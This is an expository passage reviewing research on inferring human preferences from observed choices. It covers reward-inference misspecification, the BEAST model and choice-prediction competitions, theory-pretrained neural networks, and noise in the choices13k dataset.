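The classical method assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as possible to the other. In these games, a rational player varies between the two actions, which makes sense only if both have the same average payoff. The method therefore estimates the hidden payoff as the value that makes these averages equal.

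Quantal response, one of the alternatives, applies the Boltzmann model instead. Suppose a player goes up 73% of the time. With β = 1, going up must earn about 1 point more on average than going down. Suppose also that the other player goes left half the time and the hidden payoff is the one for up and left. That payoff must then be about 2 points higher than the classical estimate.

Noti tested three other models of behaviour in games. In action sampling, players remember a sample of their opponents' past choices and choose the best response to it. In payoff sampling, they compare a few past results from each of their own actions. In impulse balance, they lean towards the action that would have earned more, and count losses twice. The sixth method, quantal regret, assumes that people tend to play with little regret, meaning that no single action used throughout would have earned them much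 more.

The payoffs in the games ranged from 0 to 22. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Typical error | Estimates within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

All four behavioural models were significantly more accurate than Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret had the lowest typical error, but its lead over the other behavioural models was statistically significant only for impulse balance. The behavioural models came close to the true payoff more often than Nash equilibrium did, but also made more large errors.

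For three of the models, the results give little evidence about whether people's errors carry over from one task to another, because quantal response and the two sampling models used parameters that earlier researchers had chosen for fitting these same games best. Noti also gave quantal regret a fairer test by fitting its parameter on 11 games and using it on the twelfth, and quantal regret still had the lowest typical error. This test applied the two-step method to real people, although the twelfth game was of the same kind as the others.

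Earlier work on the same data found no significant difference in how well the four behavioural models predicted people's choices. But when Noti used the models to recover payoffs, both sampling models were significantly more accurate than impulse balance.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much inaccuracy is acceptable. Chan and colleagues studied this by giving simulated people a range of biases and varying the strength of each. They measured how much probability a system assigned to the true rewards after observing each simulated person.

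When the system treated biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A system that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer that the two rewards are worth about the same, or that the person prefers the nearer one.

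Approximate models of the bias did much better. In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still outperformed one that assumed the Boltzmann model. Even a system with the wrong formula for short-sightedness could outperform the Boltzmann one.

More surprisingly, a biased person's choices can reveal more than a rational person's, provided the system has the right model. Random noise is the simplest case. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, which shows which one they prefer, but not by how much. How often a noisy person chooses each option also shows the strength of the preference, as with the train seats.

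Short-sightedness can also make people's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars no matter how much they valued speed. Short-sighted drivers did the same unless they valued speed very highly, and then they left the road to overtake. With four possible preferences to tell apart, watching the short-sighted drivers removed about half of the uncertainty, while watching the far-sighted ones removed almost none. In a separate test on small random environments, every bias except one based on prospect theory was, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour.

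These results come from simulations, and only a system with a precise model of the bias can use the extra information. But they remove one reason for pessimism by showing that biased behaviour need not contain less information about what people want.

### How exact the model must be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a better model of a person does not always give better estimates of the person's rewards. Designers therefore can't assume that gradually improving the model will gradually improve their systems. The researchers measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

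The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones, even though their behaviour is as close to the model as you like and the recorded actions are the most likely ones for them.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts unless their rewards are of one particular kind. With those rewards, they are far more likely to steer at exactly the recorded angles. The affected ranges of angles are so narrow that this habit hardly changes the overall probabilities, even though every recorded action falls inside them. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, because the habit has to match the data exactly.

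They also proved a more encouraging result, which excludes people of this kind:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here the rewards depend on one or more unknown numbers, and the error is the distance between the inferred and true values of those numbers. If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of at most 0.2. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the typical error that the bound allows.

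The bound has two main conditions:

- Only one set of rewards fits the person's behaviour best. Hong and colleagues call this a rather strong assumption.
- The probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the unknown numbers, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less popular, raising it further cannot make the action popular again. Many natural biases satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that does not.

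The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derived a version for short-sightedness, in which the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. With four possible moves, rewards no larger than 1, a true discount factor of 0.95 and an assumed one of 0.9, their formula allows a divergence of up to 80, whereas assuming that the person moves completely at random would give at most 1.4.

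The experiments were more reassuring than the formula. In grid worlds and a version of Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a network to imitate them, and tried to infer where the landing pad was. They started with a model of a near-optimal player, and their estimates of the pad's position improved steadily as they mixed in more of the network's behaviour. But they also used the network as the true player, so each step moved the model directly towards the correct one. Designers who are improving a model of real people can't do this because they don't have the correct model to mix in.

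Skalse and Abate looked for exact conditions under which a wrong model still leads to the right conclusions, given unlimited data, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They distinguished two levels of success. At the lower level, the inferred rewards have the same best plans as the true rewards. At the higher level, the inferred rewards also rank every other plan correctly.

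For the Boltzmann model, the lower level requires that the person takes every action at least occasionally, and takes the best ones most often in every situation. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. The higher level requires that the person follows the Boltzmann model, and only the assumed value of β can be wrong. This is why assuming β = 2 for the train seats changed the size of the preference but not its direction. A model that assumes people are perfectly rational tolerates no misspecification.

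Both guarantees require the right discount factor and a correct account of what the person thinks each action will do. Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in either would do little harm, but their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even an arbitrarily small error in either can make the inferred rewards almost unrelated to the true ones.

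This can happen with discounting. Suppose a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 a week and the system assumes 0.96. The system could add a reward of 96 for entering some situation and a penalty of 100 for leaving it a week later. With a factor of 0.96 these cancel out, because 0.96 × 100 = 96, so the system has no reason from the person's behaviour to leave them out. With the person's actual factor, they are worth 96 − 95 = 1. Multiplying both numbers by a million makes this false gain a million, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

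The same paper proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred rewards, for the Boltzmann model and any other continuous model. If someone picks an option 50.1% of the time, a slight error in measuring that figure can reverse the inferred preference. This seems less worrying than the result about discounting, since a person this close to indifference may lose little from the mistake.

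These results rest on different assumptions from Hong and colleagues' bound, which they appear to contradict. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including one with enormous rewards and penalties that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, and in their experiments the only unknown is a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between two reward functions, because two that are close together can lead to opposite plans if all the rewards are small, and two that are far apart can lead to the same plans if one is a scaled-up copy of the other.

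Limiting the possible reward functions can therefore make inference much more reliable. Skalse and Abate agree that it may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is still among those allowed. Known-reward tasks can help with the other requirement, because researchers can check whether people choose the best option most often in each situation. People who are merely careless still do, but if a bias makes a worse option the most common choice, designers need to model that bias explicitly.

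## Using behavioural theory to start a neural network on choices between gambles

Shah and colleagues could train their planner network on 7,000 examples because the people in them were simulated. Experiments with real people produce much less data, and networks trained on those small datasets predicted choices far worse than psychologists' models. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) addressed this shortage by training a network first on the predictions of a psychological theory, which were very easy to produce, and then on real people's choices.

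### Too few choices for a network

Researchers who study choices between gambles usually predict a rate, for example that 42% of people will take the riskier of two gambles. One person's choice is weak evidence of that rate, so experimenters need dozens of people for each pair of gambles, which limits how many pairs they can test. A typical psychology experiment also varies one thing at a time to test one idea, which keeps its dataset small.

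The largest public dataset in 2015 had 450 measured rates, five for each of 90 pairs of gambles. The best standard network that Bourgin and colleagues later found for such choices had around 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a pruned version still had thousands. A network that flexible can match the 450 rates in a vast number of ways, and most of them predict new pairs poorly, a problem called overfitting. A psychological theory has only a few adjustable numbers, so it can't fit all the noise in the data.

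The standard score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and observed choice rates. The scores below are multiplied by 100, so a score of 1 means predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points, and a score of 4 means about 20.

### The 2015 competition

Most psychological theories of risky choice covered only the kind of gamble that had inspired them. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues aimed to test theories on a much wider range. They described each problem by 11 features, including the payoffs, their probabilities, whether people knew the probabilities, and whether they saw the results of earlier choices. These features were enough to reproduce 14 known departures from maximising expected value (the average payoff of a gamble).

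In the first study, 125 students made 25 choices in each of 30 problems, and the researchers paid them for one choice picked at random. For the first five choices in each problem, the students had only a description of the gambles. After each later choice, they saw what both options had paid. All 14 departures appeared, though most were weaker than in the original studies, and feedback removed or reversed most of those that had appeared without it.

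The common ratio effect is an example. The students chose between 3 shekels for certain (A) and an 80% chance of 4 (B), and between a 25% chance of 3 (C) and a 20% chance of 4 (D). From descriptions alone, they chose B 42% of the time and D 61% of the time. With feedback, they chose B 60% of the time and D 62% of the time, so the effect nearly disappeared.

The departures were also largely unrelated. The correlation between showing the common ratio pattern and overweighting rare events was almost exactly zero, so a system that finds one bias in a person shouldn't assume the person has the others.

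Erev, Ert and Plonsky then ran 60 more problems, drawn at random, and published all 90 along with BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), their own best model. They challenged other researchers to predict people's choices in another 60 problems that nobody had yet run, so no entrant could fit a model to the results.

### How BEAST makes a choice

BEAST has no curve for utility and none for probability. It assumes that people have a good sense of each gamble's average payoff, and that they also imagine a few ways in which the choice could turn out. A person chooses A over B if

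[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the best estimate of the expected value, which equals the true expected value when the person knows the odds. ST is the average of the outcomes that the person imagines, and e is random error. Each person imagines between one and three outcomes for each option, using one of four "sampling tools" every time:

- **Unbiased:** the person draws an outcome with the stated odds, or remembers one from an earlier round. This favours the option that pays more most of the time, and so limits regret.
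- **Equal weighting:** the person treats all the possible outcomes as equally likely.
- **Pessimism:** the person imagines the worst outcome of each option. If the two worst outcomes are similar, or there is nothing to gain, this tool works like equal weighting.
- **Sign:** the person notices only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. Every gain counts as the full range of payoffs in the problem, and every loss as minus that range.

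Suppose a person chooses between A, which pays 3 for certain, and B, which has an 80% chance of paying 4 and otherwise pays 0. B has the higher expected value, 3.2 against 3, so the first bracket is −0.2. The person then imagines three outcomes for each gamble. The first is pessimistic, so A pays 3 and B pays 0. The second is an unbiased draw in which B happens to win, so A pays 3 and B pays 4. The third applies the sign tool to another draw in which B wins, so both payoffs count as 4. The averages are 3.33 for A and 2.67 for B, which makes the second bracket 0.67. The total is 0.47, so the person chooses A unless the random error reverses the choice.

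Another person, or the same person on another day, might imagine different outcomes. The next table gives the average advantage that each tool produces in the two pairs.

| Sampling tool | Advantage of A over B | Advantage of C over D |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Equal weighting | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Pessimism | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Sign | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Pessimism makes the largest difference between the pairs. Only B can leave the person with nothing in the first pair, but both gambles can in the second, so pessimism turns into equal weighting there, which favours the bigger prize. A person might use the unbiased tool a third of the time and divide the rest equally among the other tools. With the expected values included, this person leans towards A in the first pair by 0.8 and towards D in the second by about 0.24, which is the common ratio effect.

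With feedback, people in the model rely more on the unbiased tool. If the same person responds to feedback as strongly as the fitted model allows, the share of biased draws falls from two thirds to one in eleven after 19 rounds. The person then leans slightly towards B, as the students did.

The random error can be several shekels, much larger than these leanings, which helps explain why the students' choices were so evenly split. To predict a choice rate, BEAST simulates many people with different habits and counts how many choose each option.

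### What the entrants could and could not predict

Twenty-five teams entered, and the top 12 entries were all variants of BEAST. BEAST itself scored 0.98. Erev and colleagues calculated that it predicted the next person's choices about as well as the average choices of the first 12 people would. The winner, which added a dislike of complicated gambles when the payoffs varied widely, scored 0.89.

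Three entries were variants of prospect theory, and seven relied mainly on statistics or machine learning. The best of those seven came 14th, behind BEAST and its variants. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), by Noti and three colleagues, describes how it combined learning methods with features taken from behavioural research. This entry beat all those that used learning methods without behavioural theory.

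The contest was a fair test of prediction, but the organisers had designed the range of problems and built BEAST to suit it. They admitted that the model was inelegant and that some of its details existed only to fit their results. BEAST's success shows that a theory built for a wide range of gambles can predict choices between new gambles of the same kinds.

The organisers ran a second competition in 2018, with 210 problems for training and 60 new ones for the test. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that 19 of the 20 entries used behavioural theory in some way, and that the other entry came 16th. The winning entry, by Bourgin and four colleagues, combined machine learning with BEAST and predicted as well as the average of about 24 people. A model with no machine learning came second, matching the average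 of about 23, and the difference was not statistically significant. The competition therefore gave better evidence that theory helps machine learning than that machine learning improves on theory.

### Training on the theory first

The winning entry used quantities that researchers had derived by hand from BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues wanted a network that needed only the information a participant saw, such as the payoffs and probabilities. They built it in three steps.

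1. They generated about 100,000 new problems of the kinds used in the 2015 competition, and ran BEAST on each one to get a predicted choice rate. No person had to answer any of them.
2. They trained a network to reproduce BEAST's predictions. With 100,000 examples and no human noise, there was enough data for this.
3. They continued the training on the small set of human choices, making very small adjustments so that the network would not forget what it had learned. The setting that controls the size of the adjustments, the learning rate, was 0.000001, whereas the network's standard setting was 0.001.

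After the second step the network is an approximate copy of BEAST. It then only has to learn from the human data how to correct BEAST's mistakes, which is a much smaller task than learning from scratch how people choose. Bourgin and colleagues call the copied theory a "cognitive model prior" because it gives the network initial predictions that training on human data can change. They did the same for the 2018 competition, with 85,000 problems and an updated version of BEAST.

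The next table shows how various methods did on the 2015 test problems. The last column is the square root of the error, in percentage points.

| Method | Error × 100 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | 27 points |
| Network given features from BEAST | 1.81 | 13 points |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 points |
| Competition winner, a variant of BEAST | 0.88 | 9 points |
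| Random forest given features from BEAST | 0.87 | 9 points |
| Several methods combined, with BEAST's prediction as an input | 0.70 | 8 points |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human choices | 0.53 | 7 points |

The other standard methods without any theory also did poorly, and the best of them scored 5.52. On the 2018 test, the pretrained network scored 0.48, against 0.57 for the competition winner and 0.70 for the updated BEAST.

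These comparisons make the pretrained network look somewhat better than it is. The competitors had to predict choices that nobody had seen, while Bourgin and colleagues were working after the results of both tests had come out. They acknowledge that researchers tend to tune their methods to a test set once it is published. The tests were also small, and when Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 210 problems from a much larger dataset, BEAST's score varied widely between samples. The gap between 7.39 and 0.53 is far too large for either problem to explain, but either might explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.48.

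### Thirteen thousand problems

Bourgin and colleagues collected the larger dataset, choices13k, themselves. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems, which they picked at random from the synthetic ones. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant worked through 20 problems, 16 of them with feedback, for 75 cents plus a tenth of one randomly chosen reward. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time.

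For all its size, choices13k is experimental data, because the researchers set every prize and probability. They traded precision for variety. About 16 people answered each problem, compared with roughly 80 to 120 in the competitions' randomly drawn problems, so each measured rate is less reliable. (Other researchers later used the dataset to search for new theories, and found a bias in some of its answers.)

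With this much data, Bourgin and colleagues could measure how much starting from the theory helped a network. They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained two networks on growing shares of the rest. One started from BEAST and the other from random weights.

| Share of training data | Started from BEAST | Started from random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 problems) | 1.6 | 3.9 |
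| 100% (about 10,400 problems) | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The advantage fell to 0.09 with a quarter of the data and to 0.03 with half. With all the data it was negligible, although the network that started from BEAST needed less training to reach its final score.

So in this test the theory mainly substituted for data. That is still very useful to anyone who can't collect data on 10,000 problems. With only 4% of the training data, the pretrained network scored 1.38, slightly better than the 1.41 a random forest scored with all of it. The random forest was the best of the methods other than neural networks. Few areas of human choice have a dataset like choices13k, and a company or laboratory studying a new kind of decision is more likely to have about 1% as much data. But it would also need a theory as good as BEAST, and in most areas nobody has written one. Centaur, a language model trained on 160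 psychology experiments, starts from general text instead of a theory of choice.

### Theory as an input

The other way to combine the two is to give the theory's output to the learning program as extra input. For each problem, the program receives the payoffs and odds, BEAST's overall prediction, and a set of quantities based on BEAST's separate ideas, which might include the gap between the two worst payoffs. Plonsky and colleagues call the separate ideas "insights" and the overall prediction a "foresight".

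When Plonsky and colleagues removed either the insights or BEAST's prediction, which combines them, from the 2018 winner's inputs, its predictions got worse, in some cases much worse. With 210 training problems, the program could not learn for itself the combination that BEAST's designers had already found.

The choice of theory also mattered. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on 48 problems with known odds and no feedback, the kind prospect theory was designed for. They scored each theory alone and then as an input to a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

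| Theory | Alone | As an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Prospect theory with random error | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Prospect theory without random error | 14.06 | 2.32 |

Prospect theory does so badly alone because, without random error, it predicts that everyone will make the same choice. The forest made up most of the lost accuracy by learning how much weight to give the theory's predictions. But a better theory was still a better input, and even on these problems BEAST had half the error of prospect theory.

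The 2018 winner became BEAST-GB. GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the final article, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2025, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues conclude that BEAST-GB predicts better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. They also used it to improve BEAST. The figures that follow are from the 2024 version of their preprint.

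*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) applies the same idea to gambles described in words. A language model extracts features inspired by BEAST from the description, and a regression uses them to predict the choice.

### When theory helps despite plentiful data

Results with BEAST-GB differ from those of Bourgin and colleagues' experiment on what theory adds to a large dataset. When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on choices13k without any theory, it scored 0.915, where lower is better. Adding BEAST's overall prediction reduced the score to 0.877, and adding the separate insights improved it significantly further. Removing only the overall prediction, while keeping the insights, made hardly any difference. With that much data, the program could learn how to combine the insights, but it could not learn all of the insights themselves from the choices.

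The two results are compatible. The influence of a theory used only as a starting point can fade during training, while a theory used as an input remains available throughout. The learning methods also differed, and a network may find patterns that decision trees miss. In either case, the gain with the full training set is modest, and theory helps more when the new choices differ from those in the training data.

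Plonsky and colleagues tested this on a collection of 15 earlier experiments that He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled. Each gamble had at most two outcomes, and participants got no feedback. They measured each model's completeness, the share of the predictable variation in choices that it captures. Random guessing scores 0%, and predicting the true choice rate in the whole population scores 100%.

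BEAST's completeness was only 36% here. It assumes that people pay close attention to expected value, and in many of these experiments they did not. Prospect theory had done worse than BEAST in both competitions, but a version of it was the best behavioural model on these simpler gambles, with a completeness of 93.8%. A designer therefore can't conclude from the competitions that BEAST is the right model of people in general.

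BEAST-GB reached 94.8%, slightly but significantly more than prospect theory, even though its most important input was BEAST's poor predictions. This was possible because BEAST mostly ranked the problems correctly. If BEAST predicts 90% for one problem and 70% for another when the true rates are 65% and 55%, a learning program can correct the numbers and keep the order.

In a harder test, Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and had it predict the fifteenth, which had different participants and often different gambles. Its average completeness was 85.3%. For gambles that appeared in more than one experiment, they also compared BEAST-GB with a simple method, which assumed that people would choose as participants had in another experiment. BEAST-GB's error was 10% lower than that method's, and none of the behavioural models that He and colleagues had collected managed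 to beat it.

BEAST-GB predicts people's choices better than other people's answers to the same question do, partly for a statistical reason. The choice rate in one experiment depends partly on who happened to take part, and a model trained on many gambles averages out this variation. The result is still useful to designers, who usually have data from one setting and need predictions for another. But all 15 settings were experiments on gambles, so the test doesn't show how well BEAST-GB would predict the purchase of an insurance policy or a lottery ticket.

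### Predicted choices and wants

These models are trained to predict choice rates, not to infer what people want, so predicting a mistake scores as well as predicting a considered decision. This mattered in Noti's games, where models that had predicted players' choices about equally well differed in how accurately they recovered the hidden payoffs.

Treating expected value in BEAST as what people want, and the biased sampling tools as their errors, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. Someone who takes 3 shekels for certain because the gamble might pay nothing could be making an error or could dislike risk, and pessimism in BEAST covers both. Pretraining makes it harder still to separate preferences from errors, because a network trained on BEAST's predictions and then on human choices has no separate parts for expected value and pessimism that a designer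 could inspect or switch off. Bourgin and colleagues accept that they gave up some of the theory's interpretability, and they don't think predictive accuracy should be the only test of a model of human behaviour.

The students chose the 80% chance of 4 shekels 42% of the time before they saw any results and 60% of the time afterwards. A good model predicts both figures, but an assistant choosing for these students would also have to know which to act on. The case for acting on the later choices is weaker than it seems, because the students had been told the exact odds at the start. They learned nothing new about the gamble from the results unless they had doubted the description. If they had, their first choices reflected a belief about the experimenters as well as an attitude to risk.

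Experience can also lead people away from caution they might endorse. In another of the problems, the students could lose 1 shekel for certain or take a 5% chance of losing 20, which is the same loss on average. The choice resembles deciding whether to buy insurance. Once they could see the results, they took the gamble 63% of the time, probably because it cost them nothing in 19 rounds out of 20. A model trained on those choices would correctly predict that most people in this position go without insurance, but an assistant would need other evidence before cancelling someone's insurance.

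## Searching for a theory in ten thousand gambles, and the bias found in the data

Researchers developed prospect theory and BEAST by hand, from experiments with fewer than 300 choice problems. A dataset the size of choices13k lets a program search through far more theories than a person could write down. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports such a search on 9,831 of the dataset's problems, leaving out those with unknown odds or no feedback.

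An ordinary neural network might have predicted people's choices well without explaining them, so the researchers built a series of networks, each able to represent only one class of theory. If a less restricted network predicts choices on new problems better, those choices must contain a pattern that the narrower class of theory cannot express.

### From expected utility to comparisons between gambles

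The first network represented expected utility, with a utility curve learned from the data. The second represented prospect theory and also learned a weighting curve for probabilities. The third could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but had to value each gamble separately. All three turned these values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. The last network received both gambles together and predicted the choice directly, so the appeal of one gamble could depend on what the other offered.

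Peterson and colleagues tested the networks on about 1,000 problems kept out of training, partly by measuring how often each network favoured the same gamble as most people. The expected utility network did so 81.41% of the time, and the utility curve it learned was much like the ones economists had proposed. The prospect theory network did so 82.33% of the time. Its weighting curve exaggerated low and medium probabilities, but much less than the curves in most earlier work.

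A network free to value each gamble in any way, but separately from the other, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The biggest gain came from letting the gambles affect each other, which raised the accuracy to 84.81%. A sure $10 may seem unattractive beside a small chance of $100 and attractive beside a possible loss, and a theory that gives the $10 one fixed value cannot capture this. Such a theory also implies that if most people choose A over B and B over C, most will choose A over C, but the network that let gambles affect each other could predict exceptions.

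Raising accuracy from 81.41% to 84.81% means 34 more correct predictions per thousand problems. This is a larger share of the possible improvement than it sounds, because with only about 16 people per problem, some majorities arose by chance, and even a perfect model would miss those. The main findings also held for 1,000 further problems with new participants.

### When losses count for more

The unrestricted network showed that context matters but not how. Peterson and colleagues therefore varied what the utility curve could depend on. Including the other payoffs in the same gamble improved predictions only a little, while including the payoffs in both gambles improved them a lot.

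They then built a "mixture of theories" with two utility curves and two weighting curves. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other makes losses count for more. One weighting curve leaves probabilities as they are, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve contributes.

Suppose the loss-averse curve doubles every loss, and a coin flip wins $15 or loses $10. If the model puts three quarters of its weight on the symmetric curve and the rest on the loss-averse one, the loss counts as 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5, which is less than the gain of 15, so the model leans towards accepting the bet. With the weights reversed, the loss counts as 17.5 and the model leans towards refusing.

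The mixture predicted the majority choice 84.15% of the time, close to the unrestricted network's accuracy, and needed less data. How strongly it applied loss aversion depended mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and how widely the payoffs varied. A system that applied Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient of 2.25 to every decision would therefore misjudge many of them.

Researchers may not be able to find such a readable model even when a network predicts well. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a rule that chooses a car by counting the features that matter. Finding that rule from the choices is computationally intractable, even though an accurate formula with arbitrary weights can be easy to find.

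One part of the mixture predicted a fixed rate of mistakes whenever one gamble was clearly better than the other, instead of using the model's curves to value the gambles. These choice problems revealed a weakness in the data.

### Poor predictions for laboratory choices

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained networks on choices13k and on the laboratory data from the 2015 competition, then tested each network on both datasets. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

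| Network and training data | 2015 laboratory test | choices13k test |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgin and colleagues' network, laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Bourgin and colleagues' network, choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Peterson and colleagues' unrestricted network, choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

The first two networks started from BEAST, and the third from random weights. Both networks trained on choices13k predicted the laboratory data less well than BEAST, which scored 0.98. They should have predicted it well if choices13k were just a larger sample of the same behaviour. The test was somewhat unfair to the unrestricted network, because it included problems with unknown odds or no feedback, which the network could not recognise. Bourgin and colleagues' network had that information, but its error was still more than twice that of the version trained on laboratory data.

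Thomas and colleagues concluded that the two groups of participants had behaved differently. Few problems appeared in both datasets, so the team compared what the two versions of Bourgin and colleagues' network predicted for the same gambles. Raw payoffs and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding features devised by psychologists and simple ones such as the difference in expected value raised the share to 58%. The most informative features all described how much better one gamble was than the other. When one was much better, the network trained on choices13k predicted choice rates closer to 50–50 than the other network did.

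### Mistakes that no taste explains

The clearest cases involve dominated options. One gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

- A: a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96.
- B: a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

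A gives a 95% chance of at least $14, compared with 90% for B. It also gives a 90% chance of $96, compared with 85% for B. The two gambles are equally likely to pay at least $12, and equally likely to pay at least $90. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose A, however they feel about risk, although B's middle prize makes this easy to miss.

In the 2015 data, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominating gamble in nearly all such problems. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%. Smaller groups of participants would widen the range by chance, but they would not keep the rates below 100%.

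Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were noisier. To test this, they took the network trained on laboratory data and added two kinds of noise to its predictions. They assumed that a share g of people guess, and that everyone else decides as the students did but less reliably. The second assumption multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a factor f below one, which pulls every prediction towards 50%. If p′ is the prediction after that step, the final one is

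(1 − g) × p′ + g/2

The best fit to choices13k was g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. If the network expects 95% of students to choose a gamble, the odds are 19 to 1, and their logarithm is 2.94. Multiplying that by f gives 1.84, which corresponds to 86%, and adding the guessers lowers the prediction to 76%. A prediction of 60% falls only to 55%.

With these two numbers, the network's error on the choices13k test problems fell from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to the networks trained on that dataset. On the 2015 test, the added noise raised the error from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the students made fewer careless choices.

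The fit does not prove that 27.6% of the online participants were guessing, because confusion could produce the same choices as inattention. The online participants also had less practice, with two blocks of five choices per problem compared with five blocks in the laboratory. The laboratory is not a perfect standard either, since Thomas and colleagues cite research in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check. Still, differences in taste cannot explain why people choose a dominated gamble, so at least some of the gap must come from error. The mixture of theories had learned its fixed rate of such errors from choices13k, and that rate may not hold for other people.

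### Inattention that looks like a preference

Designers can use dominated options to estimate roughly how often people guess. Suppose a share g of answers are guesses and attentive people always avoid the dominated option. People will then choose it g/2 of the time, because half of the guesses land on it. If they choose it 10% of the time, 20% of the answers are guesses. This works best when the dominance is obvious, since even attentive people might choose B in the example above.

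Designers can then correct the other choice rates. If 70% of people choose an option and 20% of answers are guesses, the rate among attentive people is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%. This assumes that people guess equally often in every problem.

A system that skips the correction will treat guesses as evidence about what people want. The next table shows what it would infer using the Boltzmann model if β is 1 for attentive people and 20% of answers are guesses.

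| True difference in reward | Attentive people choosing the better option | Everyone choosing the better option | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 2.1 |

Strong preferences shrink the most. A different β would not fix this, because it would rescale all three differences by the same factor. Large mistakes are very rare in the Boltzmann model, but someone who isn't reading the question will guess whatever the stakes. When 11% of people choose an option that is 5 units worse, the system would underestimate how much worse it is.

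Errors can also look like an attitude to risk. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, consider people who care only about average payoffs. Suppose they choose between a gamble worth $10 on average and a sure $9, and 90% take the gamble. If a more complicated gamble with the same average lowers this share to 60%, people seem to have become more afraid of risk. If the sure amount is $11 instead, the same confusion might raise the share taking the gamble from 10% to 40%, and people would seem to enjoy risk. A system trained mostly on one of these comparisons would wrongly learn that people dislike risk, or that they enjoy it.

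Researchers disagree about how far such errors explain prospect theory itself. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Oprea asked people to value a 10% chance of $25 and a certain payment of 10% of $25. Their answers were very similar, and Oprea argued that the patterns behind prospect theory come largely from the difficulty of the task. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn describes how he and three colleagues re-analysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions. They also found that 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. The usual rate of incoherent answers in earlier studies was about 3%.

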